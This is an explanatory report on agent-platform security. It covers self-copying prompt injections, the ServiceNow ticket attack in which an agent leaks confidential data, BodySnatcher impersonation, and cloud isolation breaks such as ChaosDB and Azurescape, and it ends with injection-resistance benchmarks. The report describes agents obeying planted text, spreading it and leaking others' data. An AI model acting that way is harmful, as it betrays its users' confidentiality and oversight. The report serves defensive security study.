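On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found prompt injections that copy themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's examples copied the planted text into their own emails and files, which OpenAI compared to a computer worm. GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, found the problem in June during adversarial training of GPT-5.6, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to resist them.

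The examples affected somewhat older models. GPT-5.4 mini was vulnerable through email and files, and GPT-5.5 through a chain of Slack messages. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls and no sign of such an attack in a real incident. The injections were deliberate. CBINEWS quotes OpenAI as explaining that the attacker also aimed to make the model repeat the injection where others could read it.

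The email example does not depend on the agent's memory. If an agent copies the planted text into a reply, the email carries it to the next person's mailbox, where another assistant may retrieve it. A platform could therefore have this problem even if it kept every user's memory separate or gave its agents no memory. Text aimed at agents already circulates in public. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts containing injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but the count does not show that any agent obeyed the injections or passed them on.

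OpenAI has made self-replication one of the goals that GPT-Red pursues in training, and expects future models to resist it better. Cross adds that outside commentators also want companies to limit which agents can write and send things. Neither measure has to be perfect to stop a text from spreading, because an outbreak grows only while each affected assistant passes the text to more than one other on average. An attacker trying to steal a file, by contrast, needs only one success. In the large file-sharing simulations, assistants affected early passed the text to between 1.3 and 2.1 others, so blocking a little over half of the transmissions would have kept the outbreak from growing.

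## When have agent and AI hosting platforms themselves failed to separate customers?

Most of the attacks described so far needed a model to follow text from somebody other than its user. A fault in a platform's own code can also expose one customer's data to another, without anyone manipulating a model. Since early 2024, researchers or the companies themselves have found such faults at Asana, Google and ServiceNow, which run agents or connect them to customers' records, and at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, which run models and jobs that customers upload.

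The two kinds of failure differ in whether the attack depends on the model obeying a stranger. GitLost would not have worked on a model that never did so, because the agent would have answered the issue and left the private repository alone. A platform fault would work just as well on such a model, since the fault is in the software around it.

Planted text succeeds only some of the time, whereas an attack that exploits a fault in ordinary code tends to work every time until the provider fixes the fault. Narrow permissions limit the damage from a manipulated agent because the platform still enforces them, but they may not help when that enforcement fails. The confidentiality rule has the same weakness, because it depends on the platform correctly identifying who may read each item and who is asking.

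### Asana's MCP server

On 1 May 2025 Asana, which sells project management software, released an MCP server that let assistants such as ChatGPT look up a customer's tasks and projects. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could have shown one organisation's information to users of the server in other organisations, and took the server offline. The security company UpGuard (2025), which quotes Asana's notice to customers, thinks the bug was present from the release. That would mean about five weeks of exposure. Asana said the bug affected roughly 1,000 of its more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*.

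Ordinary use of Asana's product was enough to cross the boundary between customers. Asana stressed that it had not been hacked, and its notice blamed a bug in its code. The company offered a fuller post-mortem on request, so the public account does not establish which check failed. The server may have confused one customer's identity with another's or returned stored results to the wrong customer.

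Nudge Security lists task details, project information, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk, but only where the affected users of the server had access to them. A company was therefore much less exposed if only one junior employee had tried the feature than if a director had.

Asana had no sign that anyone had viewed another organisation's data, but it still asked customers to check what they had obtained through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. Such data is harder to find with an agent than with a web page, because the agent may have included another organisation's task in a summary without the user noticing. TechRadar therefore advised users to review their AI-generated summaries.

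Asana took twelve days to tell customers about the bug. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of Asana's status messages, shows that the company described the outage as "maintenance" from 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June, the day it notified customers. The server returned on 17 June, and Asana required each customer to reconnect manually.

Asana has since replaced the server. Developers must register an application before it can connect to the new version, and the access tokens work only with the MCP server, which limits what someone could do with a stolen token. Asana's developer guide does not link these changes to the 2025 bug. They might not have prevented it, because a server can return the wrong customer's data even when the token is valid.

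### Rogue Agent in Google's Dialogflow CX

Companies use Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud service, to build chatbots for customer support, banking and healthcare. Developers can add short pieces of Python code to a chatbot, for example to check user input, and Google runs the code in an environment it manages.

Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) reports that all the agents using this feature in one Google Cloud project (a customer's grouping of cloud resources) shared a single environment. The environment contained a file that handled every agent's custom code, and any agent's code could change that file. A person with permission to edit one agent could therefore take control of all of them.

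With that control, an attacker could read the chatbots' conversations and make the chatbots ask users for their passwords. The attacker's code, not the model, supplied the reply, which looked to the user like the chatbot's other replies.

Varonis found two related weaknesses. The environment had open internet access, even when the customer had set up Google's network perimeter to keep data from leaving. It also exposed credentials for one of Google's own service accounts. The account had few privileges, so the immediate danger was small, but customers' code should not have been able to reach it.

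All of this happened inside one customer's project. Varonis tested only in its own environment and did not show that the shared file led to another Google customer. The attacker also needed an existing permission, so the realistic threat is a malicious insider or a hijacked developer account (The Hacker News, 2026). That is much narrower than an attack open to anyone on the internet, but a company may well give its sales chatbot and its medical chatbot to different teams, and the people talking to them are usually members of the public who don't know that the two share anything.

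Varonis reported the fault in November 2025. Google released a partial fix in April 2026 and a full fix in June. An earlier fault in the same product had a similar effect. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, developers who could edit one type of connection to outside services could raise their privileges from a single agent to the whole project. Google fixed that fault in February 2025.

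Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an agent on Vertex AI, Google's service for running models and agents. The agent could obtain the credentials of a Google-managed service account and act under its identity. Google has since changed how developers deploy such agents.

### ServiceNow, with and without persuasion

Large organisations use ServiceNow's software for IT tickets and other internal requests, and each customer has its own copy, called an instance. The security company AppOmni published two findings about ServiceNow's agents, only one of which required manipulating a model.

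In the 2025 finding, an employee can file tickets but cannot read other people's. The employee plants text in a ticket, and an administrator later asks an agent to categorise that ticket. The agent has limited abilities, but the text leads it to enlist a more powerful agent, which copies a confidential ticket into the one the employee can read. AppOmni found that the attack worked with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. By default, agents deployed in the same place joined one team and could find each other, often without the administrators realising.

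ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. The case is similar to Bob's ticket, but with a second agent as an intermediary. Both agents used the administrator's permissions, which the platform enforced correctly.

In early 2026, AppOmni disclosed BodySnatcher, a vulnerability in ServiceNow. ServiceNow had given every customer's instance the same secret for connecting outside chatbots to its agents. Anyone with the secret could impersonate a user by supplying that person's email address, without a password or a second form of identification. An outsider could therefore act as an administrator at a company they had no connection with, and did not need to plant any text to do so.

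ServiceNow shipped its customers a sample agent that could create records in any table, including the one for user accounts. AppOmni used it to create a new administrator account. The agent was working as designed, since the request appeared to come from an administrator. The tool required approval before each step, but the attacker could approve the steps because they were posing as the person whose approval was needed.

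Customers' instances were separate, but the identity checks and credentials protecting them failed. Every instance used the same secret when each should have had its own, so a single leaked value could be used against all of them. AppOmni judged that the weak identity check and the shared secret posed fairly little practical risk on their own. Without the agents, an impostor could do little more than send misleading messages to support staff, but the agents let one take over the whole instance.

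CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow agents, called it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found, but that claim is hard to check. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and by 30 October ServiceNow had changed the secrets, removed the sample agent and fixed most of the instances it hosts. Customers running their own copies had to install updates.

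AppOmni warns that customers may have built the same weakness into their own integrations, which ServiceNow's fix would not cover. Outsiders also have little information about how well the platform contains its agents. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, found no published description of ServiceNow's sandboxing, though the company may well have sandboxing it doesn't describe.

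### Uploaded models that run code

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, but some model file formats can also hold code. Python's "pickle" format, for example, can carry instructions that a computer executes as it loads the file, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft* explains.

An uploaded model is therefore a shared artifact like a ticket, because one person writes it and a system that also works for other people opens it. An attacker who uses a ticket has to persuade the agent to act, whereas software that loads a pickle file runs the code inside it.

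In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz published findings on three services that run customers' models or training jobs. Wiz argued that such services are especially prone to isolation failures because running a customer's model is "equivalent to executing arbitrary code" (*SAPwned*).

The first such failure was at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and run them online. Wiz uploaded its own model and used it to run code on Hugging Face's infrastructure. Wiz reported that a malicious model could have accessed other customers' models on the shared machines. A malicious application could also have compromised the shared system that builds customers' applications, and from there tampered with software that others relied on. The two companies worked on the repairs together, and Hugging Face published its own account, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some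 worrying security issues*.

At Replicate, which also runs models for customers, the weak boundary was the network. Customers package each model and the software it needs in a container, which is supposed to run separately from the others. But a malicious model shared part of its network with Replicate's internal systems, and the traffic there was unencrypted. According to Wiz, as quoted in The Hacker News (2024), an attacker could have seen every customer's prompts and results. Wiz reported the problem in January 2024. Replicate encrypted its internal traffic and removed some of the containers' network privileges within 24 hours, according to Plushcap's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, a summary of Replicate's post.

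SAP AI Core lets businesses train and run models on SAP's cloud. Wiz ran an ordinary training job, bypassed the controls on the job's network access and obtained customers' private files. It also obtained credentials for customers' accounts at other cloud providers, including Amazon and Microsoft, as Security Affairs' *SAPwned flaws in SAP AI core could expose customers’ data* reports. SAP patched the flaws in May 2024, and Wiz published its findings in July, according to SC Media.

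Three services had the same type of problem, which suggests a common cause, and Wiz's explanation is plausible. These cases don't show how common the problem was, because the published series includes only services where Wiz found something. The difficulty of running strangers' code isn't new, since cloud companies had done it for years before anyone uploaded a language model. Wiz also blamed the speed at which AI companies were growing. In CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face*, Wiz's head of research, Shir Tamari, recommended isolation and segmentation so that a malicious model can't reach anything else.

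Researchers have kept finding related faults since then. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025), a talk by two Wiz researchers, covers the three services along with work on NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. A fault in a shared component like this can affect many hosting companies at once, however carefully each has written its own code.

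Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in the Python library that Google's customers use to upload models to Vertex AI. The library used a predictable name for the storage area and did not properly check who owned it. An attacker working from their own Google Cloud project could replace another customer's model during the upload, and the replacement would run code in that customer's environment. The storage boundary between customers failed without the victim downloading anything from a stranger. Google has fixed the library.

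A poisoned model can also compromise a company when the platform keeps its customers separate. In Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, an attacker publishes a poisoned model in a public repository, and a team at a company downloads it and deploys it on Vertex AI. The model can then copy the company's other models, including ones trained on sensitive data. The attack can spread this way because separation within the customer's own environment is weak.

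In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the applications that people publish on model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face, where visitors can try or fine-tune a model online. They found that these applications are weakly isolated and often built by untrusted developers. Visitors who trust the site may know nothing about the developer.

### Has anyone taken customer data?

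| Case | Boundary that failed | Where it lay | Customer data known to have been taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asana, 2025 | Not made public | Between customers | None known |
| Rogue Agent, 2026 | Execution, network and credentials | Inside one customer's project | None known |
| ServiceNow planted ticket, 2025 | None: the agents used valid permissions | Inside one customer | None: a test |
| BodySnatcher, 2026 | Identity and credentials | Between outsiders and each customer | None known |
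| ServiceNow open endpoint, June 2026 | Identity | Between outsiders and some customers | Outsiders queried customers' tables |
| Hugging Face, 2024 | Execution | Between customers | None reported |
| Replicate, 2024 | Network | Between customers | None known |
| SAP AI Core, 2024 | Network and credentials | Between customers | Researchers reached private files; no theft reported |
| Vertex AI model uploads | Storage | Between customers | None reported |

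Outsiders are known to have read data from real customers' systems without the provider's agreement in only one case, and it had little to do with AI. In June 2026 ServiceNow found that an endpoint, an address where its software answers requests from other programs, could give information to callers who had not signed in. The Hacker News (2026) reports that ServiceNow restricted the endpoint to signed-in users on 5 June.

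By then somebody had already used the vulnerability. RH-ISAC's *ServiceNow Unauthorized Access Vulnerability Enabled Unauthorized Customer Data Access*, an alert from an industry group for retail and hospitality, attributed the activity to unknown attackers. On 10 June ServiceNow gave a milder account, summarised in iThome's *ServiceNow公布安全事件初步調查，稱資料查詢活動可能來自研究人員*. The company said the queries had begun on 2 June and that it believed they probably came from security researchers or customers' own testing. The researchers told ServiceNow they had not used or kept the data.

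That may well be true, but the evidence is largely the researchers' own account. Outsiders had still read data from companies' systems without signing in. ServiceNow had received a similar report on 22 April. If that report concerned the same fault, the endpoint stayed open for more than six weeks after the first warning.

In July, attackers began exploiting a flaw in ServiceNow's AI Platform that let outsiders run code, according to SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of ServiceNow Vulnerability Seen Days After Disclosure*. The known attacks were on customers who run their own copies, according to Paganini (2026), in *Attackers Exploit Critical ServiceNow RCE Flaw CVE-2026-6875*. ServiceNow had already updated the instances it hosts and saw no evidence of attacks on them. A hosting provider's mistake can expose all its customers at once, but the provider can also fix it for all of them before most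 have heard of the problem. In August, ServiceNow patched three more maximum-severity flaws, two of which let outsiders run code, according to Arghire (2026), in *ServiceNow Patches 3 Critical Code Injection Vulnerabilities*.

For the other cases, the lack of known attacks is reassuring only if the records would have shown one. Google and Varonis both report no sign that anyone used Rogue Agent in a real attack. But Varonis found that Google's customer logs did not record the change to the shared file, and that an attacker could restore the chatbot's visible settings afterwards. Customers could look for unusual edits to their chatbots, but they could not inspect the environment where the damage would have been.

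After an intrusion is confirmed, customers still depend on the provider's logs to work out what was exposed. TechInformed noted that after ServiceNow closed its endpoint, customers had to find out which tables outsiders had queried and whether those tables held passwords or access tokens, which would keep working until someone replaced them.

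## What do earlier cloud isolation failures teach?

Cloud companies had to keep different customers' programs apart on shared machines long before they hosted agents. Since 2021, researchers have broken that separation several times. One failure was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense and involved no language model. Cloud engineers already had a standard repair for that kind of fault. Agents would need a similar repair, but it is harder to build.

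### How a cloud keeps customers apart

Giving every customer a separate physical computer is expensive, so most customers share hardware. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and processor features help keep it separate from other virtual machines on the same hardware. Containers use fewer resources because they share one kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel limits what each program can see and do, but a program may need hundreds of kernel functions, and a flaw in any of them could let the program escape its container.

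Separating customers' machines is not enough, because their programs also connect to storage, databases and the provider's management services. Wiz's *Modeling Tenant Isolation* lists further boundaries. Each customer can have separate credentials that give no access to anyone else's resources. Network rules can block connections between different customers' machines. The provider can also encrypt each customer's data with a different key, so that someone who obtains another customer's file cannot read it.

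AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs short programs on demand, shows how much memory strong separation used to require. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), AWS considered containers too weak a barrier between customers and built Lambda on traditional virtual machines, which use a lot of memory. *Firecracker* (2020), a blog summary of the engineers' paper, explains that a server may have a terabyte of memory while a Lambda program may need only 128 megabytes, so about 8,000 programs could fit on one server. A virtual machine run by QEMU, a widely used program for running them, adds 131 megabytes. If each of the 8,000 programs had its own virtual machine, this overhead alone would use up the whole terabyte.

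AWS wrote Firecracker to replace QEMU, with about 50,000 lines of code instead of 1.4 million. It leaves out support for displays, speakers and other hardware that programs in a data centre never use, and less code leaves fewer places for a flaw. Each small virtual machine adds about three megabytes of memory use and starts in roughly a tenth of a second, so AWS can run each customer program in its own. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) reported in *Firecracker* that the system was already handling trillions of requests a month. At the time, disk access was much slower than the hardware allowed.

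### Failures in Microsoft's cloud

Cosmos DB is a database service in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In 2021 it included notebooks, web pages where customers could run code on their data. Wiz's *Case Study* concludes that each notebook probably ran in a container inside a virtual machine, but code in a notebook could still take over its container, reach the service's management system and obtain the keys to other customers' databases. Anyone with such a key could read, change or delete everything in the database. Wiz called the vulnerability ChaosDB.

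According to Wiz's *ChaosDB explained*, the management system for one region listed more than 500 instances of Cosmos DB, and a single certificate worked in several regions. Microsoft told Wiz that several thousand customers were affected. Some were affected even though they had never used the notebook, because Microsoft had switched it on by default for accounts created from February 2021 (Wiz, *ChaosDB*, 2021). The notebook switched off if a customer didn't use it for three days, but an attacker could have copied the key by then.

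Wiz reported the problem on 12 August 2021 and saw two days later that Microsoft had disabled the notebook feature. Any key already copied would still have worked, so the US cybersecurity agency CISA urged all Cosmos DB users to generate new keys, according to TechRadar's *CISA urges all Microsoft Cosmos DB users to update passwords now*. Microsoft said in *Update on the vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) that neither outsiders nor researchers accessed customer data. Wiz wrote that it had gained "complete unrestricted access" to thousands of customers' databases. Both statements can be true if Wiz obtained keys but didn't use them to read anyone's records.

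Azure Container Instances, which runs customers' containers for them, had a stronger design. It ran each customer's containers on a separate virtual machine, so a program that escaped its container would find no other customers' containers there. Escape was possible because the service still used container software from October 2016, but the design allowed for that. Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape* traces the failure to a management service that relayed commands to customers' machines. With each command, it sent a token that was valid for the whole cluster of machines, even though the receiving machines did not require one. A customer who had taken over their own machine could read the token and use it to control every other customer's containers in the cluster. The cluster Unit 42 examined held about 100 customer workloads.

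Microsoft stopped sending the token. Unit 42 then found that the same service trusted an address supplied by the customer's machine, which gave an attacker another way to reach the same result. Microsoft added a check on the address. Microsoft's *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerability in Azure Container Instances Service* (2021) reports no unauthorised access. The company advised customers who shared clusters with the researchers to revoke any privileged credentials deployed before 31 August.

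A few months later, someone else escaped a container in the same service. *Azure Container Instances Escape (EN)* (2022) describes a failed attempt to reach other customers from there. It failed because each account still had its own virtual machine and Microsoft had closed the Azurescape routes. The virtual machine had been a sound boundary between customers, but the token had given them a way around it.

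Azure Automation, which runs customers' scripts, relied on a weaker boundary. Several customers' scripts shared a virtual machine, each in its own sandbox. A small local service ran beside each sandbox and issued tokens for that customer's account. *AutoWarp* (Tsarimi, 2022) reports that these services did not check who was asking and that the sandboxes did not separate network traffic within the machine. One customer's script could therefore request another customer's token.

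A stolen token gave the thief whatever permissions the customer had given their scripts. Tsarimi, who works for Orca Security, looked only at which accounts the tokens belonged to, and found a telecommunications company, two car manufacturers and a banking conglomerate among them. He reported the fault on 6 December 2021. Microsoft fixed it four days later by requiring each request to include a secret available only in the right sandbox. Microsoft reported in *Disclosure of Vulnerability in Azure Automation Managed Identity Tokens* (2022) that it had found no evidence of misuse.

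Cosmos DB failed again, in a way that suggests the lesson of ChaosDB was only partly learned. Wiz's *CosmosEscape*, published on 30 July 2026, describes a shared gateway that translated customers' queries into code and ran it. The restrictions on that code were too weak, so a customer could take control of the gateway and reach a signing key that would retrieve the database key of any Cosmos DB customer in any region. Private databases were exposed too, because the gateway enforced their network isolation.

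Microsoft's own products, including Teams and Copilot, store data in Cosmos DB, so a fault there can compromise an AI assistant whose own code is sound. Microsoft blocked the attack within 48 hours of Wiz's report in November 2025, but did not finish replacing the underlying design until July 2026. Microsoft's logs showed no activity other than the researchers' testing.

In every one of these attacks, code that one customer controlled could access credentials for other customers' resources, usually because a shared management service had put them within reach or failed to guard them. None of the attacks broke through a virtual machine.

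### On whose behalf?

The AWS case involved a different mistake. AppSync, a service for building interfaces to data, needs access to its customers' databases. A customer grants this access by creating a role, a set of permissions that another party can take on, with a policy listing who may use it. Datadog Security Labs' *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022) shows that the typical policy named only AppSync. But AppSync works for every AWS customer, so the policy protected the role only as long as AppSync never used it on behalf of the wrong customer.

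AWS AppSync checked that a role belonged to the account of the person trying to use it, but a fault in how it parsed requests let callers bypass the check. An attacker who knew the identifier of a victim's role could make AppSync use it and read the victim's database through an interface in the attacker's own account. Datadog reported the fault on 1 September 2022, and AWS fixed it five days later.

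The victim would have had trouble noticing, because their logs would show AppSync using a role it was allowed to use. AWS had better records, and it searched them back to the launch of the service and concluded that the only accounts involved belonged to the researcher (AWS, 2022).

Fixing the parser repaired the deputy. Customers can also protect themselves if the deputy must state on whose behalf it acts and the owner's policy checks the answer:

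allow(request) only if caller = AppSync and on_behalf_of(request) = owner's account

An attacker's request would then carry the attacker's account number, and the victim's policy would refuse it even if AppSync's check had failed. AWS uses a similar check for outside companies that work in their customers' accounts. Each such company gives every customer a different "external ID" and sends it with every request for that customer. If Bob signs up with the same company as Alice and enters her role as his own, the requests carry Bob's ID and Alice's policy rejects them. Datadog Security Labs' *Securely integrating with customers' AWS accounts, supply chain security* advises these companies to ask customers to enforce the IDs. The company has to choose each ID, since Bob could otherwise supply Alice's.

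These conditions are optional, and *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* notes that customers routinely leave them out. A provider can compensate by enforcing a rule for everybody. Datadog Security Labs' *Amplified exposure* describes how Amplify, an AWS tool for building apps, created roles that anyone in the world could use. After Datadog's report in January 2024, AWS changed its central identity systems so that nobody could create such roles and outsiders could not use existing ones. Customers therefore did not need to find or edit their old policies.

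For an agent, the simplest equivalent would be for the platform to attach the user's name to every request. With a shared agent in Slack, a colleague's question would then reach the file system under the colleague's name instead of the builder's, and the file system could refuse it. The platform would have to take the name from its own record of who signed in, not from the caller, who supplied it in BodySnatcher.

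Attaching the user's name would not stop Bob's ticket, because Alice's agent really is working for Alice. The attacker in the AppSync case had to make a request from an account of their own, and AWS knew which account it was. Bob makes no request to the file system. His influence gets there through the model, so the statement would need to cover everyone whose text the agent had read:

on_behalf_of(request) = {Alice, Bob}

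The agent would then be unable to open a discount file that accepts requests only on Alice's behalf. This is the integrity rule, except that the file's owner enforces it and does not have to trust whoever configured the agent. The platform would have to compile the list from provenance labels, because a model under Bob's influence could leave him out. Owners would also have to write policies for such lists, which they may not do reliably, since many AWS customers omit a condition that names a single account.

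### Content that carries its reader's authority

Since around 2000, web developers have had to deal with attackers like Bob, who only leave text for someone else to open. In stored cross-site scripting, Bob posts a comment containing a small program on a website that doesn't handle comments safely. The site saves the comment and later sends it to Alice as part of a page. Her browser runs the program with her login, so it can read her messages or post under her name. Browsers grant these powers based on which site a program came from, and Alice is signed in to this one. Her browser has no record of who wrote each part of the page, so it can't tell Bob's program from the site's own.

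Such programs can also spread. In 2005, one copied itself into the profile of each MySpace user who viewed an infected profile, and reached more than a million users within a day.

The main fix is to encode whatever users write so that browsers display it as text and never run it. This works because web pages have a formal grammar in which code and text look different. A language model has no such grammar, for the reasons David C gave about SQL injection. Many large sites also serve uploaded files from a separate web address where nobody is signed in, a precaution that does not depend on a formal grammar. A malicious program in an uploaded file may still run there, but it cannot use anyone's login.

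The problem persists in newer products. Tenable's *Microsoft Azure Data Explorer Cross-Tenant Data Leak with Custom Dashboard* (2026) describes how an attacker could fill a data dashboard with malicious queries in their own Azure tenant, then share it to take private data from a victim's system in another tenant. This presumably worked because the queries ran with the victim's permissions.

GitHub applies the idea of reducing authority when it runs automated jobs. When an outsider proposes a change to a public project from their own copy of its code, the project's workflow may test the change automatically, which means running a stranger's program. GitHub normally gives the job read-only access to the project and withholds the project's secrets, without trying to judge whether the program is malicious. This leaves little for a malicious program to steal. The drawback is that tests that need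 a secret fail or have to wait until a maintainer has reviewed the change.

This is close to David C's rule of dropping to the writer's privileges, but GitHub applies it to proposed code and not to most other text. A workflow that starts when a stranger opens an issue can receive the project's secrets, and so can one started by a trigger GitHub provides for jobs such as labelling outsiders' pull requests. These exceptions were reasonable while workflows ran only fixed steps, but they meant that the agents in "Comment and Control" and the Cline attack could access secrets.

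### Judging isolation with PEACH

After finding several of these faults, Wiz proposed a way to review a cloud service before somebody breaks it. In *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications*, Wiz argues that the industry had no common vocabulary for isolation, no minimum standard, and no agreement about what providers should tell customers. A reviewer lists every interface that customers can use, notes how complex it is and whether customers share it, and identifies the boundary behind it. The reviewer then rates that boundary on five factors, whose initials spell PEACH. Wiz uses ChaosDB as its worked example.

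| Factor | What it requires | What was wrong in ChaosDB |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Tenants and machines have only the permissions they need | A customer's machine had access to a shared administrator certificate |
| Encryption | Each tenant's data has its own key | One shared key protected every customer's database key |
| Authentication | Each tenant uses its own validated key to contact the management system | The management server accepted certificates that callers had made themselves |
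| Connectivity | Machines cannot connect to each other unless the tenants involved agree | Network rules applied only inside the customer's container |
| Hygiene | No stray secrets, software or logs lie within reach | The customer could obtain unrelated certificates and keys |

A service that scores badly can simplify the interface, strengthen the boundary or give each customer a separate copy of a shared component. Wiz's *Improving Tenant Isolation* acknowledges that budgets matter and warns against "over-isolation". It describes a container as usually adequate for a simple interface but not for a complex one, and recommends repeating the review before each major release because new features can weaken an old design.

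That advice applies directly to agents. Wiz gives a data entry form as an example of a simple interface. A support form is just as simple as long as the software behind it only stores what people type. Once an agent reads the tickets and can call tools, the same form accepts requests for anything the agent can do. The page looks the same, so a company could easily add the agent without reviewing the form again.

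PEACH would help check whether an agent platform isolates its customers from one another. ServiceNow's shared secret, for example, would have failed its authentication and hygiene requirements. PEACH would not catch GitLost, because the agent, the private file and the public issue all belonged to one tenant. GitHub's service could meet all five requirements and still let the agent post the file in public.

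### How far the comparison holds

Firecracker separates customers without interpreting what their programs contain, so a persuasive request inside a program to be let out would have no effect. Alice's agent, however, has to read Bob's ticket and act on at least part of it to answer him.

The contrast is only partial, because cloud boundaries have often failed where the provider's code had to interpret something a customer supplied. AppSync parsed a request, the relay in Azure Container Instances used an address from a customer's machine, and the Cosmos DB gateway turned queries into code. Microsoft could repair the relay by accepting only valid addresses, which engineers can define exactly and test for. Nobody can define a valid ticket that way, since a customer may need to write almost anything.

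Customers also want different things from the two systems. Two companies that use Cosmos DB have no reason to exchange data through it, so Microsoft can forbid all contact between them and treat any exception as suspicious. Alice, however, wants her agent to receive Bob's question and answer him, so her platform has to decide which information may pass and for what purpose.

Cloud engineers plan for a break-in, and the same approach applies to agents with little change. The designers of Azure Container Instances assumed that some customer would escape from a container, so they put a virtual machine around it. Wiz recommends the same approach after CosmosEscape. A shared service needs at least one strong boundary with a small attack surface, and its operator should treat everything inside as under the tenant's control. At Alice's support desk, this would mean assuming that Bob controls the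 agent from the moment it reads his ticket, and checking what it can reach. The permissions listed in the agent's settings may not show everything it can reach. In Azurescape, the token that gave control of the whole cluster arrived with a routine command.

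## How often do planted instructions succeed against current models?

Instructions that Bob plants in a support ticket would usually fail against a current model, though it is still prudent to design the support desk as if he controlled the agent from the moment it read his ticket. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect injections in the company's own test, so roughly one attempt in 480 worked. The previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 96.23%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that Astra's sister model, GPT-6 Sol, resisted 97.13% in an October update. On this test, about 14 times as many attempts succeed against GPT-6 Sol as against Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers a newer model than either.

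Anthropic's reported attack success rates vary with the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Digital Applied (2026), which summarises Anthropic's June system card, reports that on coding tasks, attackers who adapted their text succeeded 2.09% of the time against the same model and 0.41% against the newer Claude Fable 5.

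### What a success rate counts

A model's rate can vary widely between tests. The table gives four rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, from the Astra card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected apps | Fixed | Each known attack | 0% |
| Search and function calls | Fixed | Each known attack | 9.0% |
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks | Adaptive | Every attempt | 3.77% |
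| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed, repeated | Scenarios with a success within 15 attempts | 27.0% |

A fixed test replays a collection of known attacks. It is cheap and repeatable, but it goes out of date as developers learn to defend against those attacks. On the connected-apps test, the share of attacks resisted rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 100% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since retired both of its fixed tests because recent models do too well on them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, could still break nearly every model it was used against, up to and including GPT-5.5, despite that model's perfect score on the connected-apps test.

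GPT-Red is adaptive, meaning that it revises its attack based on the model's responses. The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker's skill as well as the model's resistance. When people and GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, the people succeeded in 13% of them and GPT-Red in 84%. The human results alone would have made the model look fairly robust.

Tests also differ in how they treat repeated attempts:

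average rate = successful attempts / all attempts

rate within k attempts = scenarios with at least one success in k attempts / all scenarios

OpenAI's 3.77% and Gray Swan's 27.0% are compatible because they count attempts differently. OpenAI's figure is an average, so every failed attempt lowers it, even if a later one works. Gray Swan's figure is the rate of success within 15 attempts, and that kind of rate can only stay level or rise as more attempts are allowed.

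OpenAI added the GPT-Red results to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August. Indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Sol's figure matches the 96.23% resistance in the Astra card. Luna did best on this test but worst on the fixed attacks through search and function calls, where 10.3% succeeded against it, so a buyer's choice of model could depend on which test they saw. TechRepublic notes that these percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

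Recent progress looks larger on some tests than on others. In OpenAI's test, the average attack success rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold improvement. Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 attacks from its competitions earlier in 2026. In that test, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on, roughly a threefold improvement.

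Different counting methods explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so its own test may overstate their resistance. The outside result is still a substantial improvement. But Gray Swan's attacks predate Astra's release, and an attacker who tuned them to Astra might achieve a success rate above 8.5%.

### Colleagues in a shared workspace

The developers' tests mostly place the planted text where the agent will read it. In an office with hundreds of files, the agent may never open the file that contains it. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures exposure (whether the agent read the planted text) separately from success.

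The 180 attack cases come from 15 tasks in investment banking, law and management consulting. Each task has between 115 and 328 files, along with email, chat and a calendar. The attacker is typically a colleague or collaborator who can write to shared folders but can't see everything the user can. An attack succeeds if the agent takes a specific unauthorised action, such as putting a confidential valuation where the attacker can read it. Each of 12 models attempted every case once.

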